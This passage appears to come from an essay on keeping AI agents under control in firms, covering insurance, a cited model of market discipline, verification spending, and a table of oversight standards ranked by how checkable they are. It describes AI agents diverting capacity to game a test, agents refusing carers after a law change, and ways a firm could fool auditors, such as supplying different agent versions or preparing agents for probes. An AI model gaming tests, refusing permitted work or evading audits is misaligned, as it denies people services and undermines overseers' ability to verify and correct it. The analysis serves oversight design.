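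This depends on what insurers and customers can see. An insurer has to know which firms have kept control, and it will charge only for losses it might have to cover. If agents keep refusing carers after the law has changed, the firm may never face a claim for damages, so the premium needn't rise. Liability is also limited by what the firm can pay. Customers have even less information than insurers. *Humanwashing* criticizes the usual definition of a "human in the loop" as so vague that it means almost nothing in practice, and any firm can put the phrase on its website. The benefits claimants aren't customers, since the agency chooses the firm.

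Prices might restrain the agents directly. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorized task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agents value both their firm's profit and the score from the test. When they divert more capacity, firms have less use for workers, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to shift capacity back to it.

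A shared risk weakens this effect. Suppose a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output becomes more likely as agents divert more capacity. This risk reduces the value of future profit to the agents but not the value of the test score, so diverting capacity becomes more attractive. The economy can then settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot.

In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification. If all firms verify more, wages rise, useful AI work becomes less profitable, and part of the benefit disappears. People may be no better off overall, though they can gain if firms together move a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification. This supports a common rule over letting each firm decide, but the result is theoretical. Pinter took the model's illustrative numbers from AI models' own estimates, so his finding that diversion is low for now deserves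 little weight. The discipline also works only on agents that care about their firm's profit, and a profitable firm can still ignore what the legislature wants.

### What an outsider can check

If markets and regulators depend on what they can see, the standards that are easiest to check have the best chance of surviving. The table lists the standards roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| What the rule requires | How an outsider could check | How a firm could still mislead her |
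|---|---|---|
| Enough capital | Ask the bank | Move the money out afterwards |
| Working appeals | Count appeals, reversals and delays | Discourage people from appealing |
| Few errors | Decide a random sample of cases again | Leave some decisions out of the files |
| Complete records | Compare the log with records the agents can't edit | Invent entries that no other record contradicts |
| Conduct that follows a change of purpose | Rerun a day's cases under both purposes | Supply a different version of the agents |
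| Honest reasons | Change one fact at a time and rerun the case | Prepare the agents for the facts she is likely to change |
| A manager who understands the agents | Question her and test her predictions | Coach her for the test |

An outsider can check the first four without running the agents. She needs a working copy of the agents to check the next two, which a regulator can demand but a customer usually can't. A manager's understanding is the hardest to check, because a manager who is confident but not competent may give the same interview answers as a competent one. Human approval of each decision is also hard to check, because an outsider can see the signature but not whether the employee thought about the file before signing.

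A rule that is easy to check may not be worth much by itself. A firm could have ample capital and few errors even if nobody could redirect its agents. If a regulator enforced only the rules that are easy to check, a firm under competitive pressure would cut spending on everything else.

A better approach is to make the harder requirements easier to check. Suppose an examiner gives the manager 20 pairs of old claims. In each pair, the agents decided one claim wrongly, and she has to say which. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right in about two of a hundred attempts. A manager who knows her agents well enough to be right about 85 percent of the pairs would do so in about 93.

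If the pass mark is 15, the examiner fails 98 percent of managers who guess and wrongly fails 7 percent of those who understand. In the two-firm game, a fine of about 3.3 would then be enough, compared with 10 for the regulator who made more mistakes. This assumes that a firm that drops control also loses the manager who understands its agents. The examiner has to know the right answers in advance, though, so a manager could pass without knowing how her agents would handle a kind of claim that nobody had seen before.
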